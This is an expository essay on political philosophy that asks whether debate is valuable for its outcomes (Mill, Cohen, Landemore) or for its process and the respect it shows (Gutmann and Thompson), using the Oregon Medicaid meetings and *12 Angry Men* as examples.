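# The value of debate: process, outcome and deliberative democracy

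## What process and outcome mean in a debate

A debate is an exchange of arguments between people who disagree, most often about what is true or what to do. Legislatures, courts, universities, neighbourhood associations and families all hold debates. Since ancient Athens, philosophers have asked what debate is good for. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson name Aristotle as the first major theorist to defend public discussion of the laws. He thought that ordinary citizens who debate and decide together can reach a better decision than experts acting alone, though he still preferred aristocracy.

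Aristotle's point concerns the outcome of debate. Many later writers thought it left something out, because people seem to have a claim to be heard on decisions that affect them, whether or not hearing them improves the decision. Others argue that public reasoning gives a government its standing to enforce a decision on people who think it wrong. The dispute is usually described as "process" against "outcome", but Ziliotti (2020), in *Democracy's Value*, complains that theorists of democracy have no agreed meanings for the basic terms and so sometimes talk past one another.

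### Kinds of debate and kinds of outcome

The question of whether a state should pay for an expensive medical treatment can lead to three kinds of debate. Two candidates for governor may argue about it on television. They are performing for the audience, neither expects to convert the other, and the broadcast ends without a decision. Researchers may argue about whether the treatment works. This is an inquiry, and it can go on for as long as the evidence stays unclear. Legislators may argue about whether to fund the treatment. They have to vote at some point, and the result binds everyone, including those who spoke against it.

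Deliberation is the weighing of reasons for and against a view or decision, and political theorists usually use the word to mean the kind of argument that takes place in a legislature. Gutmann and Thompson distinguish it from talk shows and academic seminars because people who deliberate argue to influence a decision rather than for truth's own sake. They still need to be truthful, because a false reason cannot justify a decision.

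The word "outcome" is just as loose. Jean Goodwin's *Argument Has No Function* (2007) summarises how the philosopher Douglas Walton sorted arguments by the shared goal of the conversation. An inquiry aims to prove or disprove a hypothesis, a negotiation aims at a settlement both parties can live with, and a deliberation aims at the best available course of action. In a persuasion dialogue, people try to resolve an issue or at least clarify it. In this scheme, even a quarrel aims to bring hidden grievances into the open so that a relationship can continue.

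Oregon's debate over Medicaid in the early 1990s produced several of these results at once. The state had limited money for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost and benefit, and placed capping a tooth far above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings, revised its proposals in response to what citizens said, and consulted them again. Gutmann and Thompson report that most observers thought the new list better than the old one. Once legislators saw which treatments the poor would lose, they found more money. Participants came to understand which values they shared and which they did not. Some disagreement remained, and the legislature settled the matter by majority vote.

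So the meetings produced a settlement, changed some minds, built some understanding and, if the observers were right, led to a better answer. Any of these can happen without the others. Two people can agree on something false, and a debate can teach each side why the other holds its view without changing anyone's opinion. The Oregon account also comes from two advocates of deliberation, and there is no comparable case without the meetings to set against it. They do fault the meetings because the poor citizens whom the rationing would hit were largely absent.

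### Whether argument has a function

Goodwin thinks it is a mistake to single out one of these many goals as the most important and judge every debate by it. She criticizes theorists, including Walton, who make what she calls a function claim. They hold that an argument belongs to a joint activity, such as a dialogue; that the activity's function is to bring about a social good, such as the rational settlement of disputes; and that the rules of good arguing are the rules people must follow for the activity to achieve that good.

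Goodwin grants that argument is useful, but she objects that nobody has produced evidence that arguing regularly has the good effect in question, while there is evidence of other effects. Deborah Schiffrin described people who argue for the sake of it and to maintain their relationships. Gary Fine found that contests let bright high-school debaters test the limits of acceptable behaviour by trying out outrageous arguments. When Goodwin asks students, they readily say that arguing makes people angry. She also speculates that the rich and powerful may favour settling disputes by argument because they have the education and confidence to win.

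Goodwin also argues that proving a function would not determine the rules. Every society needs somebody to raise its children, but it can give the job to parents, elders or trained specialists. Similarly, many different rules about who has to prove what could help settle disputes equally well.

Not everyone accepts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* presents "epistemic betterment", meaning better-supported belief and understanding, as the aim of argument across a whole field of study. Patterson (2011), in *Functionalism, Normativity and the Concept of Argumentation*, begins a reply to Goodwin on behalf of the functionalists. Theorists can also answer that they are describing an ideal, not what usually happens. Goodwin responds that an ideal needs a defence too, such as by showing that it helps people criticise real arguments better than a skilled arguer could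 without it.

Her case is strongest against claims about argument in general and much weaker against claims about a single institution. She allows that people design institutions for purposes and should investigate whether the institutions serve them. So it makes sense to ask what a legislature's debates are for, though the answer may not apply to a seminar or a quarrel.

### Instrumental, non-instrumental and expressive value

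A thing has instrumental value when it is good because of what it brings about. Ziliotti's example is the fence around a house, which is worth having because it keeps the family safe. Non-instrumental value is the value a thing has apart from what it brings about. Friendship is a typical case, since someone who keeps up with another person mainly for private gain is not really a friend. Expressive value is a kind of non-instrumental value that an act has because of what it shows. Gutmann and Thompson find it in the Oregon meetings, where officials showed respect for citizens by consulting them before the decision.

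People can value debate for its process without valuing it for its own sake. One reason is that they can value a process only for what it achieves. Cross-examination is part of how a trial runs, and lawyers value it because it exposes lies. *Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism* (Destri, 2020) makes a similar point about democracy. People who justify democracy by results alone are still assessing a procedure, because they care whether it produces good decisions on average.

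Debate could be good apart from its effects without being good for its own sake. Ziliotti gives two examples of things whose value comes from something else, but not from their effects. Members of a political party value its flag because it stands for the party, and a participant's part in the 1963 March on Washington had value because the march did. Similarly, a debate could be good because it represents the equality of the people in it, or because it is one part of a society whose members treat one another as equals.

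Destri complicates this with the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. People value the pen for its own sake, not for what they could write with it, but its value derives from the Proclamation. So people can value something as an end even if its value derives from something else, and a defender of debate may claim that this is true of debate.

This matters to anyone choosing whether to hold a debate or do something else. If a procedure's worth is only instrumental, people should abandon it as soon as another works better, as Destri notes of democracy. If a debate's worth is expressive, better results from another method are not enough reason to replace it, though a better way of showing the same respect might be. A sham consultation, where officials have already decided and everyone knows it, would have no expressive value.

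### A cake, a trial and a gamble

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of how a procedure relates to its result. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks whether there is a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure, which later writers call a procedure-independent standard, and, if there is, whether any procedure is sure to meet it.

Suppose several people want to share a cake, and a fair division is an equal one. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. A cutter who wants as much cake as possible and can cut evenly will make all the pieces the same size, because the others will pick any larger ones first. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because the standard for a fair division is fixed before the cutting, and the method is sure to meet it. He thinks it is rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

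A criminal trial also has an independent standard: the court should convict if and only if the defendant committed the offence. But no rules of evidence guarantee that result. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person, through nobody's fault. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice.

Gambling is an example of pure procedural justice, in which a fair procedure makes the result fair and there is no other standard to check it by. If people bet voluntarily, nobody cheats, and each bet has an expected gain of zero, then whatever each player holds at the end is fair, or at least not unfair. This works only if the players actually place the bets. Almost any distribution of money could have come from fair gambles, so the fact that it could have does not make it fair. *Procedural justice* (2014), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, by contrast classes both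 the cake and the trial as "impure" cases, because people judge those procedures by their results.

Public debate differs from dividing the cake because nobody has found a way of arguing that always reaches the right answer. Rawls compared politics to the trial. He judged laws by his principles of justice, and thought any workable constitution would sometimes produce unjust ones. He expected discussion to help, because no legislator knows everything the others know or can draw every inference they can draw together, but he did not think it could guarantee a just result.

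He also noticed that the standard does not always determine which law is just. His principles require a society to save, for example, but they fix the rate of saving only within limits. Within those limits, a law is just if a legislature acting under a just constitution has actually passed it. Rawls calls this quasi-pure procedural justice. It is not fully pure because the vote does not make the chosen rate the only right one, though people who wanted a different rate cannot show convincingly that the majority was wrong.

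A similar mixed answer seems right for public debate in general. An argument about whether a bridge is safe is like a trial. An argument about whether a town should spend a gift on a park or a library, when either would be a decent use of the money, is closer to the gamble. One test is whether the debate would still be needed if somebody already knew the right answer. An infallible witness would make most of a trial unnecessary, and an infallible engineer would do the same for the argument about the bridge, but the town would still have to choose between the park and the library. Much of the dispute about the value of debate is over how many public questions are like the bridge, and whether people are entitled to a debate even about those.

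### Correct decisions and legitimate ones

Destri, following the philosopher David Estlund, separates a decision's content from its pedigree, meaning the way people arrived at it. The content makes a decision correct or incorrect. The pedigree determines whether it is legitimate, which means that officials may impose it even on people who think it wrong. This explains why a wrongful conviction after a properly conducted trial is a mistake but is not the same as a lynching. Similarly, a foolish tax can be legitimate if a legislature passes it after a fair debate and an honest vote, while a sensible tax can be illegitimate if a general who has seized power decrees it.

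According to Rawls, citizens normally have to comply with what the majority enacts, but they need not think it just, and they would be mistaken to submit their judgement to the vote. An outvoted citizen who keeps arguing is therefore doing nothing improper. Rawls also thinks that citizens may refuse to comply with some unjust laws.

Even people who justify democracy wholly by its results need to distinguish process from outcome. Destri observes that if they accepted only correct decisions as binding, each decision would bind because it was correct, and it would make no difference that it was made democratically. They therefore treat every decision from a generally reliable procedure as legitimate, unless it is gravely unjust.

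### Deliberative and aggregative democracy

Deliberative democracy is the theory that citizens and officials must justify collective decisions through public reasoning among free and equal people, and not only by counting votes. Gutmann and Thompson give it four features. Citizens and their representatives give one another reasons; everyone to whom they address the reasons can understand them; the process ends in a decision that binds all citizens for a time; and citizens can challenge that decision later. (They would also write in some principles about the content of laws, such as freedom of religion, and keep those open to revision as well.)

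They test the definition on unfriendly ground, the argument that preceded the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

- **Reason-giving.** President George W. Bush's administration tried to justify the war to Congress and then to the United Nations. The requirement does not cover every choice directly. Governments may bargain, or order secret operations, as long as somebody justifies the use of those methods at some point in a deliberative process.
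- **Accessible reasons.** Most of the arguments rested on claims that almost anyone could assess. An appeal to divine revelation alone would have failed the test. Citizens may rely on experts who explain the basis of their conclusions and whom they have independent grounds to trust. Secret intelligence can pass only if there are good reasons for the secrecy and a later chance to challenge the evidence. Critics of the war got that chance, and the evidence turned out to be wanting.
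- **A binding decision.** At some point the president had to choose, and deliberation about whether to go to war stopped.
- **Openness to later challenge.** Argument about whether the decision had been justified carried on. It could not undo the invasion, but it could influence the reconstruction and the next election. Gutmann and Thompson want decisions kept open because people make mistakes, and because the losers accept a decision more readily if they have a chance of reversing it.

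The main rival to deliberative democracy is aggregative democracy, the theory that democracy combines people's existing preferences fairly without requiring people to give reasons for them. People can vote, directly or through representatives, or officials can put their preferences through a cost-benefit analysis, which is roughly how Oregon arrived at its first list. Aggregative theorists often compare elections to a market in which parties are producers and voters are consumers. In this comparison, campaign debate works like advertising.

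Rawls had already given a reason to doubt the comparison. In an ideal market, the result is efficient even though buyers and sellers all pursue their own advantage and none has an opinion about efficiency. No known constitution turns self-interested votes into just laws in the same way, so legislators and citizens have to use some judgement about what justice requires.

Gutmann and Thompson grant that aggregation has real advantages, since it produces a definite result without anyone lecturing people about what they ought to want. They object that a method which starts from existing preferences also tends to accept the existing distribution of power, and offers no process through which citizens might come to see that distribution differently. A citizen who objects to the method of counting also cannot register that objection as one more preference to count. They concede that deliberation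 seldom produces consensus and has no built-in way to stop. Oregon needed a vote in the end. Any working deliberative democracy will also count votes, so the dispute is over whether counting them is enough.

Four views of what makes a debate worth having draw on these distinctions.

| View | Where the value of debate lies | Is there a standard of rightness apart from the procedure? |
|---|---|---|
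| Debate finds the truth | In its results: truer beliefs and better decisions | Yes, and debate is an imperfect way of meeting it, like a trial |
| Everyone affected has a claim to a hearing | In how people treat one another, whatever they decide | There may be, but the claim does not depend on it |
| Debate makes collective decisions legitimate | In the public justification of a decision to those it binds | Holders of the view disagree |
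| A debate needs both a fair process and good results | In a fair procedure that also tends to get things right | Yes, but a decision can miss it and still be legitimate |

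## The view that debate is valuable because it finds the truth

The first of the four views holds that a debate is valuable to the extent that it leads people to true beliefs and right decisions. On this view, a courteous, well-attended meeting would be bad if it talked a town out of a true belief about its bridge. Philosophers call this an epistemic view of debate because it concerns knowledge, truth and the quality of judgement.

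The case for this view starts from the fact that people make mistakes and are slow to notice their own. Each also knows things that others do not, as Rawls observed of legislators. An error that one person cannot see may be obvious to someone with a different history or a reason to look for it, and argument brings it into the open. Since people act on what they believe, fewer false beliefs should mean fewer bad decisions. The view also fits what people seem to be doing when they argue. In *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (2018), Estlund and the political theorist Hélène Landemore call it common sense that people would not exchange reasons unless they thought there was something to figure out.

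### Mill's grounds for free discussion

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this view in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He opposed the silencing of opinions, whether by governments or by public disapproval. He thought it mainly harmed people other than the speaker, because they lose the chance to discover that they are wrong or to understand better why they are right. He wrote that the number of people hurt by censorship would make some difference if an opinion mattered only to its owner.

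Suppose first that the silenced opinion is true. Mill's argument then goes as follows.

1. Nobody is infallible, and neither is any age. Every age has held opinions that later ages found false or even absurd.
2. People can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience is not enough without discussion, because somebody has to work out what it shows.
3. So people have good reason to rely on an opinion only if others have been free to attack it and have failed to refute it.
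4. Whoever silences an opinion removes this safeguard and decides the question for other people without letting them hear the other side. Mill calls this an assumption of infallibility.
5. So being sure that an opinion is false does not justify silencing it.

Mill considers an obvious reply. Governments levy taxes and fight wars on the strength of fallible judgements, and nobody concludes that they should do nothing. Why may they not ban dangerous opinions on the same basis? His answer is that there is a great difference between acting on an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it and assuming that it is true in order to prevent the attempts. He adds that people could not be so sure of Newton's physics if nobody were allowed to question it. (Physicists later found that Newton's theory was only approximately right, which rather helps Mill's point.)

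Mill did not think that truth wins by itself. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought the only advantage of a true opinion is that people tend to keep rediscovering it until persecution fails to suppress it. Even so, the philosopher Fabienne Peter (2016), in *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy*, thinks he may have been too optimistic about how much public discussion advances the search for truth.

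Mill thought it more common for each side to have part of the truth. He says that popular opinions on moral and political subjects are often true but seldom the whole truth, and that the unpopular opinion usually contains some of what is missing. His example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked modern civilisation in the eighteenth century, when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill thought the admirers were nearer the truth overall, but that Rousseau saw truths they missed, including the worth of a simple life and the harm done by an artificial society. This part of the argument depends on Mill's belief that very few people can weigh two opposed considerations fairly on their own, so the balance has to come from a struggle between people who each press one side.

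Finally, the silenced opinion may be false. Mill thinks that people who never hear a true opinion contested forget the reasons for it and hold it as a "dead dogma", with no answer to the simplest objection. Students of geometry can learn the proofs without meeting an opponent, because there is nothing to say on the other side. But Mill estimates that in morals and politics, three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the case for its rivals. He also thinks people need to hear the rival case from someone who believes it, because their own teachers will not present it at full strength. Mill thinks that people who never hear an opinion contested also forget what it means. His example is the Christians of his day, who sincerely agreed that the poor are blessed but went on living by the customs of their class.

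Mill counts these two losses separately, so he ends with four grounds for free discussion, only some of which require anyone to change their mind. If the silenced opinion is true, the full benefit comes when somebody gives up a false belief for it, although an opinion that survives an honest attack does become more trustworthy. If each side has part of the truth, somebody has to accept part of the other side's view. The last two grounds apply even when nobody changes their mind, because both sides may now know why they believe what they do and what it commits them to.

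The people who change their minds need not be the debaters. Mill admits that free discussion often makes partisans reject a truth more violently because an opponent stated it. He expects the benefit to go to calmer, more disinterested bystanders. By this standard, a televised debate between two candidates for governor can be worthwhile even if they have no hope of converting each other.

Mill valued disagreement only as a means. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and on balance he thought this a good thing. He wanted teachers to find a substitute for the missing opponents, such as Socrates' questioning or the formal disputations of the medieval schools. So even on the last two grounds, people could do without debate if some other exercise kept their understanding alive.

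### Cohen's epistemic conception of democracy

Mill defends the freedom to discuss, but he does not argue that a public that discusses a question and then votes on it will decide well, and he wanted educated people to have extra votes. Epistemic democrats defend democracy on the grounds that it tends to reach correct decisions. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, therefore agrees with Landemore that Mill is more of an "epistemic liberal" than an epistemic democrat.

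The philosopher Joshua Cohen set out the democratic version in a 1986 article, "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy". According to Schwartzberg, he was responding to the political scientist William Riker, who had argued that vote results are too unstable and ambiguous for talk of a popular will to make sense, and that elections exist to let people remove officials. Cohen allowed that this might defeat anyone who defined the popular will as whatever majority voting produces, but he thought almost nobody did. Rousseau, for one, held that citizens voting on a law give their opinion on whether it conforms to the general will, which is roughly the common good. In his view, a citizen who loses the vote was mistaken about the general will.

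Cohen's conception has three elements:

1. **An independent standard of correct decisions.** This is a procedure-independent standard, here an account of justice or the common good that does not depend on current consensus either.
2. **A cognitive account of voting.** A vote expresses a belief about which policy is correct by that standard. It does not express a personal preference.
3. **An account of decision-making as the adjustment of beliefs.** People revise their views partly because other people's beliefs are evidence about the correct answer.

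Suppose legislators are voting on whether to fund an expensive medical treatment. According to aggregative democrats, each vote records a preference, so it cannot be wrong. According to Cohen, a vote in favour amounts to a claim that a just policy would fund the treatment, and that claim could be false even if the vote were unanimous. A legislator who finds that most colleagues with hospital experience disagree has some reason to be less confident.

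Cohen took his own standard largely from Rawls: equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off. He thought that if these principles guided public deliberation, the majority's judgement would be good evidence of what the principles required.

The first two elements make it possible for a debate to find the right answer, but they do not show that debates do find it. Even the third does not strictly require a debate, since a voter could learn what others believe from the tally. Cohen's support for trusting majorities included the Condorcet jury theorem, on which a large majority can be very likely to be right without any discussion. A defender of debate therefore needs to explain what debate adds to voting.

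### What argument adds to counting votes

Estlund and Landemore explain this view with the jury in the film *12 Angry Men*. At first, eleven of the twelve jurors want to convict a young man of murdering his father. There is an eyewitness and plenty of other evidence. A majority vote would convict him at once. By the end, all twelve vote to acquit.

One thing the jurors do is discard bad arguments. The murder weapon, a switchblade, seems unusual enough to point to the defendant until Juror 8 produces one like it, which he bought cheaply around the corner. After that, the argument from the knife no longer counts. When people vote without talking, bad arguments still affect the total, and they can only hope that errors in opposite directions cancel out.

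The jurors also combine pieces of information that meant little separately. Many had noticed red marks on the sides of the eyewitness's nose without knowing what to make of them. Together they realise that she usually wears glasses. As Landemore recounts in *Hélène Landemore's "Democratic Reason"* (2013), a short piece about her book, the jurors then ask whether the witness would have been wearing her glasses in bed, and even the most stubborn juror has to admit that she probably was not. Juror 5, who grew up in a violent slum, knows how people handle a switchblade, and this casts further doubt on her story.

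At first the jurors' question seemed to be whether anything could outweigh the word of an eyewitness, but now it is whether she could have seen the killing clearly at all. The jurors need not be especially wise or good to get this far. One wants to get to a baseball game, one is a racist, and another lets his feelings as a father distort his judgement. Landemore argues that Juror 8 could not have reached the result alone, however sound his first doubts were. She and Estlund think that twelve copies of him would have done worse than the mixed jury. They support this with a theorem about diverse groups of problem-solvers, though its relevance to politics is disputed.

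The obvious weakness of the example is that it is fictional. The scriptwriter put flaws in the evidence and people in the room who could find them. Another writer could have shown eleven jurors who were right at the start and a twelfth who talked them out of it. The film shows how argument could improve a verdict, but not how often it does. The jurors correctly conclude that the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt, but the film never settles whether the young man did it.

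One psychological theory would make the film's story less of a lucky accident. In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) propose that human reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments. They start from the fact that people depend heavily on what others tell them, and that others may mislead them. Listeners therefore judge how far to trust the speaker and check new claims against what they already believe. As a result, they may not believe an honest speaker whom they have no special reason to trust. That speaker can instead offer an argument, which starts from things the listener already accepts and shows that it would be inconsistent to reject the conclusion. Speakers who can construct arguments and listeners who can assess them will share more information, and more reliable information, than people who have to rely on trust.

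If this is right, people should be biased when they produce arguments and much fairer when they judge other people's. Psychologists have long known that people look for evidence in favour of what they already think, and usually treat this confirmation bias as a defect. Mercier and Sperber say we should expect it from someone trying to convince others. People who struggle to find objections to their own view find them easily when someone else holds it. So when people who disagree debate, each side collects the best case for its own position and the other side checks it. Mercier and Landemore apply the theory to deliberative democracy and predict that a group with diverse opinions will reason better than individuals. Where everyone already agrees, nobody checks the arguments, and the members' arguments make one another more confident.

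This would explain why Mill wanted people to hear the opposing case from its believers. But it is a theory about biological function, according to which reasoning persisted because it improved communication. Mercier and Sperber say explicitly that skilled arguers seek support for their views, not the truth. If truth emerges, it is because the listeners are hard to fool. The psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that it then came to support reflective thinking and decisions about consequences as well. If he is right, people can think a question through alone better than the argumentative theory might suggest.

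### Whether political questions have correct answers

Cohen's first element has attracted the most criticism. Schwartzberg thinks it is obvious that democracies deal largely with questions that have no true answer. In her example of welfare policy, experts might predict which bill would most reduce poverty and which would most reduce fraud. But legislators have to decide which aim matters more, and it is much less clear that this decision could be right or wrong.

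In *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics* (Knight, Landemore and colleagues, 2016), the political theorist Urbinati goes further. She points out that the people who campaigned for the vote asked for liberty and equal rights, and did not claim that they would make wiser decisions. She also thinks that it makes no sense to settle a question of truth by voting, and that democracy's great merit is that citizens remain free to revise their decisions.

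Estlund and Landemore reply that general scepticism about moral truth has implications that most critics of epistemic democracy reject. If no moral question in politics has a right answer, then there is no right answer to whether societies should respect legal rights or avoid wars of conquest. They add that "correct" can mean objectively true, but it can also mean the best answer by the standards of a particular culture at a particular time.

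Cohen's own work suggests a middle position. *The epistemic value of the democratic process* (2008) explains it as the view that what is politically right is roughly what ideal democratic agents would agree on. Actual voters can then be wrong, because they are not ideal and may agree on something else. This does not require the right answer to exist apart from anything people could accept. But if ideal agents would also disagree about welfare policy, there is still no correct answer.

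The replies work against the sweeping form of the objection but do little against the modest one. Some political decisions are plainly wrong, and a debate that prevents one of them is valuable. On other questions, like the town's choice between a park and a library, debate may still uncover a fact, such as that the land for the park floods. But once the facts are in, someone who values debate only for the truth has no reason to want the town to go on talking.

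Schwartzberg's solution is to drop the independent standard and keep Cohen's other two elements. In what she calls judgment democracy, citizens still form and test judgements through public debate, though these may be judgements about their own interests. The procedure gets its authority from treating citizens equally as judges. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the procedure is worth having because it finds the truth.

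### Whether anyone could tell that debate finds the truth

Even if there are correct answers, showing that debates tend to reach them seems to require comparing the results of debates with those answers. But as Schwartzberg notes, anyone who knew the answers could act on them directly and would not need a debate.

There is a good reply, at least for factual questions. At the roundtable that Knight and colleagues published, Landemore said that people can check whether a policy works by looking at its results. Nobody knows on the day of the vote whether an economic policy will succeed, but social scientists may be able to tell several years later. If a method has usually done well in the past, it makes sense to use it again.

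She concedes that moral questions are harder, and tentatively suggests looking at which norms spread among nations, such as human rights or the abolition of torture. This seems a weak test, since many societies once accepted slavery. Mill warned that agreement on a false opinion is as dangerous as agreement on a true one is healthy.

Another participant, the philosopher Daniel Viehoff, had a better argument. Most people think that some of their friends have sounder moral judgement than others, without supposing that anybody has complete access to moral truth. They can judge procedures in the same way. One method is to test a procedure on questions whose answers are not in dispute and then trust it on the rest, much as a laboratory tries a new medical test on patients whose diagnosis is certain. Estlund and Landemore cite evidence of this kind, including experiments in which groups that talked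 more solved riddles better than groups that talked less. They also report that the political theorist Sean Ingham doubts that success on agreed questions is much evidence of success on disputed ones. A medical test may fail on a kind of patient that the laboratory never tried, and a procedure could well fail on disputed political questions for the same reason.

Mill's claim was more modest. He thought that people are fallible and have no independent way to confirm an opinion, so the most they can do is leave it open to attack and see whether it survives. This is a reason to prefer open debate to censorship, but it does not help much in comparing debate with other open methods, such as private study followed by a vote.

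### Whether debate rewards skill instead of truth

An eloquent speaker can win with a bad case, as Mill knew. He thought the worst offences in debate were arguing sophistically, suppressing facts and misrepresenting the other side, and that people continually commit them in good faith, so the law cannot do anything about them. Goodwin similarly suspects that educated and confident people benefit most from arguing. Peter cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that group members sometimes drop a correct belief to go along with the majority or an especially forceful participant, particularly if they were unsure to begin with.

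Mercier and Sperber reply that people are better at evaluating arguments than is commonly thought. They describe a 1979 experiment in which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave participants arguments for a compulsory examination for final-year students. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should have to take the exam because graduates did. Participants whom the exam would affect were much more persuaded by the strong arguments than by the weak ones. Other researchers have found that people can usually spot fallacies, and that members of a group judge how clever someone is by the quality of their arguments, rather than judging the arguments by how clever they think the speaker is.

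The qualification about who would be affected matters a great deal. A juror has one case to think about and knows that the verdict depends on twelve people, whereas a voter in a national election has little reason to examine each argument closely and may be more easily misled by a good speaker. Many of the experiments on groups also use puzzles whose answer is easy to demonstrate once somebody has found it, and few political questions are like that.

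So the reply depends on how people arrange the debate. Mill thought that opposing opinions should have defenders of equal talent and energy, and that the danger came from hearing only one side. Bernard Manin, a political theorist, traces organising deliberation as a debate for and against a proposal back to Greek and Roman writers. He thinks people have forgotten this practice because today's citizens' juries and similar forums emphasise discussion. A skilled advocate does less harm when the other side has one too. Knight, the political scientist at the roundtable, argues that the epistemic benefits of democracy also depend on conditions that reduce inequalities of power. When only one side can afford advocates, people who value debate for the truth have no particular reason to trust the result.

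### Whether experts should decide instead

If the point of debate is to find the right answer, it may seem better to leave the question to the people most likely to find it. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, gives this worry as one serious reason many theorists try to keep the search for correct answers out of their accounts of democracy. The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts the argument and concludes against democracy.

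Landemore denies that the experts would do better. She argues that a larger and more inclusive group is likely to contain more ways of thinking about a problem, and that this matters more than its members' average ability. Because political problems are so uncertain, nobody can tell in advance whose way of thinking will be useful. Where including everyone is impractical, she recommends a random sample. Peter doubts that her argument covers enough cases. It seems to work for solving problems and making predictions, but many democratic decisions involve neither, and the kind of diversity that helps a group find answers may not be the kind that comes from including everyone.

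Other epistemic democrats claim, more modestly, that democracy only has to be good enough. Estlund, for example, thinks that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. This may well be a sound reason not to let experts rule, but it concerns what citizens can reasonably accept, so someone who values debate only for the truth it yields cannot use it. That person has to show that Landemore is right, or let the experts decide wherever they do better.

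Even if questions were left to experts, the experts would have to argue with somebody. Mill observed that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory unless objectors have a chance to show that it is not. Sunstein's work on judges, as Peter reports it, suggests that experts left to agree among themselves are no safer than anyone else, because panels of three like-minded judges tend to vote for more extreme positions than mixed panels do. Mill also wanted ordinary people to understand the opinions they live by, which they cannot do if only specialists discuss them.

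These points support public debate, but not necessarily public decision-making. Mill's own proposals partly reflected this distinction. Schwartzberg describes how, in a later book on representative government, Mill wanted an elected assembly to air the nation's opinions and keep control over a small body of trained people, who would do the skilled work of legislation for which he thought the assembly unfit.

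## The view that debate is valuable because people are owed a hearing

Many people think that those who have to live with a decision are owed a hearing before it is made, even if the hearing would not change the result. They would object if a small group of experts wrote laws without consulting anyone, even if those laws were better than an elected assembly's. Someone who values debate only for its results would have no reason to object.

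### The claim at its strongest

Suppose an engineer correctly reports that a town's bridge is unsafe, and the council closes it without speaking to anyone first. The closure cuts a farmer off from half her land. Hearing from her first might have had benefits. She might have known of a ford that the engineer had missed, or she might have resented the closure less after a chance to speak. But suppose a hearing would have had no such benefits. There is no ford, she would have been just as resentful, and she even agrees that the bridge had to close. She still seems to have a complaint about how the council treated her.

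People also complain in private life when they are not consulted. A man whose sisters sell their late mother's house without asking him may feel wronged, even if they got an excellent price and he would have agreed to the sale, because the house was partly his.

A sceptic can explain these reactions away. Hearings usually do some good, so people come to expect them, and the expectation persists even in an invented case where the hearing is stipulated to be useless. The expectation is sensible, because real councils can never be sure in advance that they have nothing to learn. The brother in the house sale still complains after he learns the price, which seems to fit this explanation badly, but a sceptic could call that habit too, and more invented cases will not settle the matter. A defender needs to explain why a hearing should matter apart from its effects. Gutmann and Thompson appeal to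 respect, and the philosopher Thomas Christiano appeals to equality.

On either account, a hearing requires more than a chance to speak. The people making the decision have to consider what the speaker says and be able to explain why they decided as they did, though they do not have to decide in the speaker's favor.

### Giving reasons as a form of respect

Gutmann and Thompson start from the fact that a government's decisions bind people who did not make them. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, they conclude that officials cannot rightly settle an issue just by claiming to know which policy is right for everyone else. Officials have to ask the people who will live with the results. If they don't, they treat citizens as things to manage rather than as participants in governing themselves, and they lack an adequate justification for imposing the decision.

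The reasons should also appeal to principles that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject, so it is not enough to say that the majority favours a policy or that it serves the national interest. Gutmann and Thompson add that if a government's main reason for a war turns out to be false or, worse, deceptive, this calls into question both its case for the war and its respect for citizens.

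On this account, a debate has some value even if nobody changes their mind. Gutmann and Thompson ask opponents of abortion, for example, to consider the other side's view on its merits unless there is specific evidence that it depends on bad motives or a bad upbringing. Two people who do this show each other respect even if they still disagree completely. Mill could find value in their debate only if somebody learned something from it.

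Kuyper (2018), in *The Instrumental Value of Deliberative Democracy*, writes that the idea that deliberation fulfills a basic duty of equal respect is widespread among theorists, though many now also argue, or argue instead, that deliberation produces good results. If there is such a duty, somebody who neglects it wrongs a particular person, even if better decisions for everyone else outweigh that wrong.

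### What the Oregon meetings improved and what they expressed

The Oregon commission made its first list of treatments in good faith, aiming to do the most good for the most people on a fixed budget. It ranked some life-threatening conditions low because they were expensive to treat or because few people had them, so tooth-capping came out above appendectomy. After the outcry, the commission sponsored community meetings rather than adopting the result of a survey or referendum. Gutmann and Thompson say it recognized that most people had no settled opinion on such a complicated question and that their answers would depend on the wording. At the meetings, it asked participants to speak in the "first person plural", as members of a state with a shared interest in health care. Consultation and revision took about a year.

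Besides the revised list and the larger budget, the consultation brought out a problem that the commission had not asked about. Only people below a certain income depended on the programme, so any rationing would move care from some poor people to others. Participants who thought this unfair had to go beyond the agenda to say so, because it treated the budget as fixed.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the meetings. The outcry came before them, and a commission embarrassed about tooth-capping might have corrected the list on its own. The legislators found the extra money when they saw which treatments they would have to cut, so the list may account for some of the improvement. Gutmann and Thompson credit the deliberative process as a whole, which includes the legislature's debates.

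We can more easily isolate what the meetings expressed. Suppose the commission had met in private and produced the same revised list, and the legislature had found the same money. Patients would have received the same treatments, but in Gutmann and Thompson's view something would still be missing, because officials would not have shown their fellow Oregonians that their views counted. Now suppose the commission had held the meetings, listened carefully, and found good reasons to keep the original list. There would have been no improvement, but the commission would still have shown Oregonians respect if it had explained its reasons.

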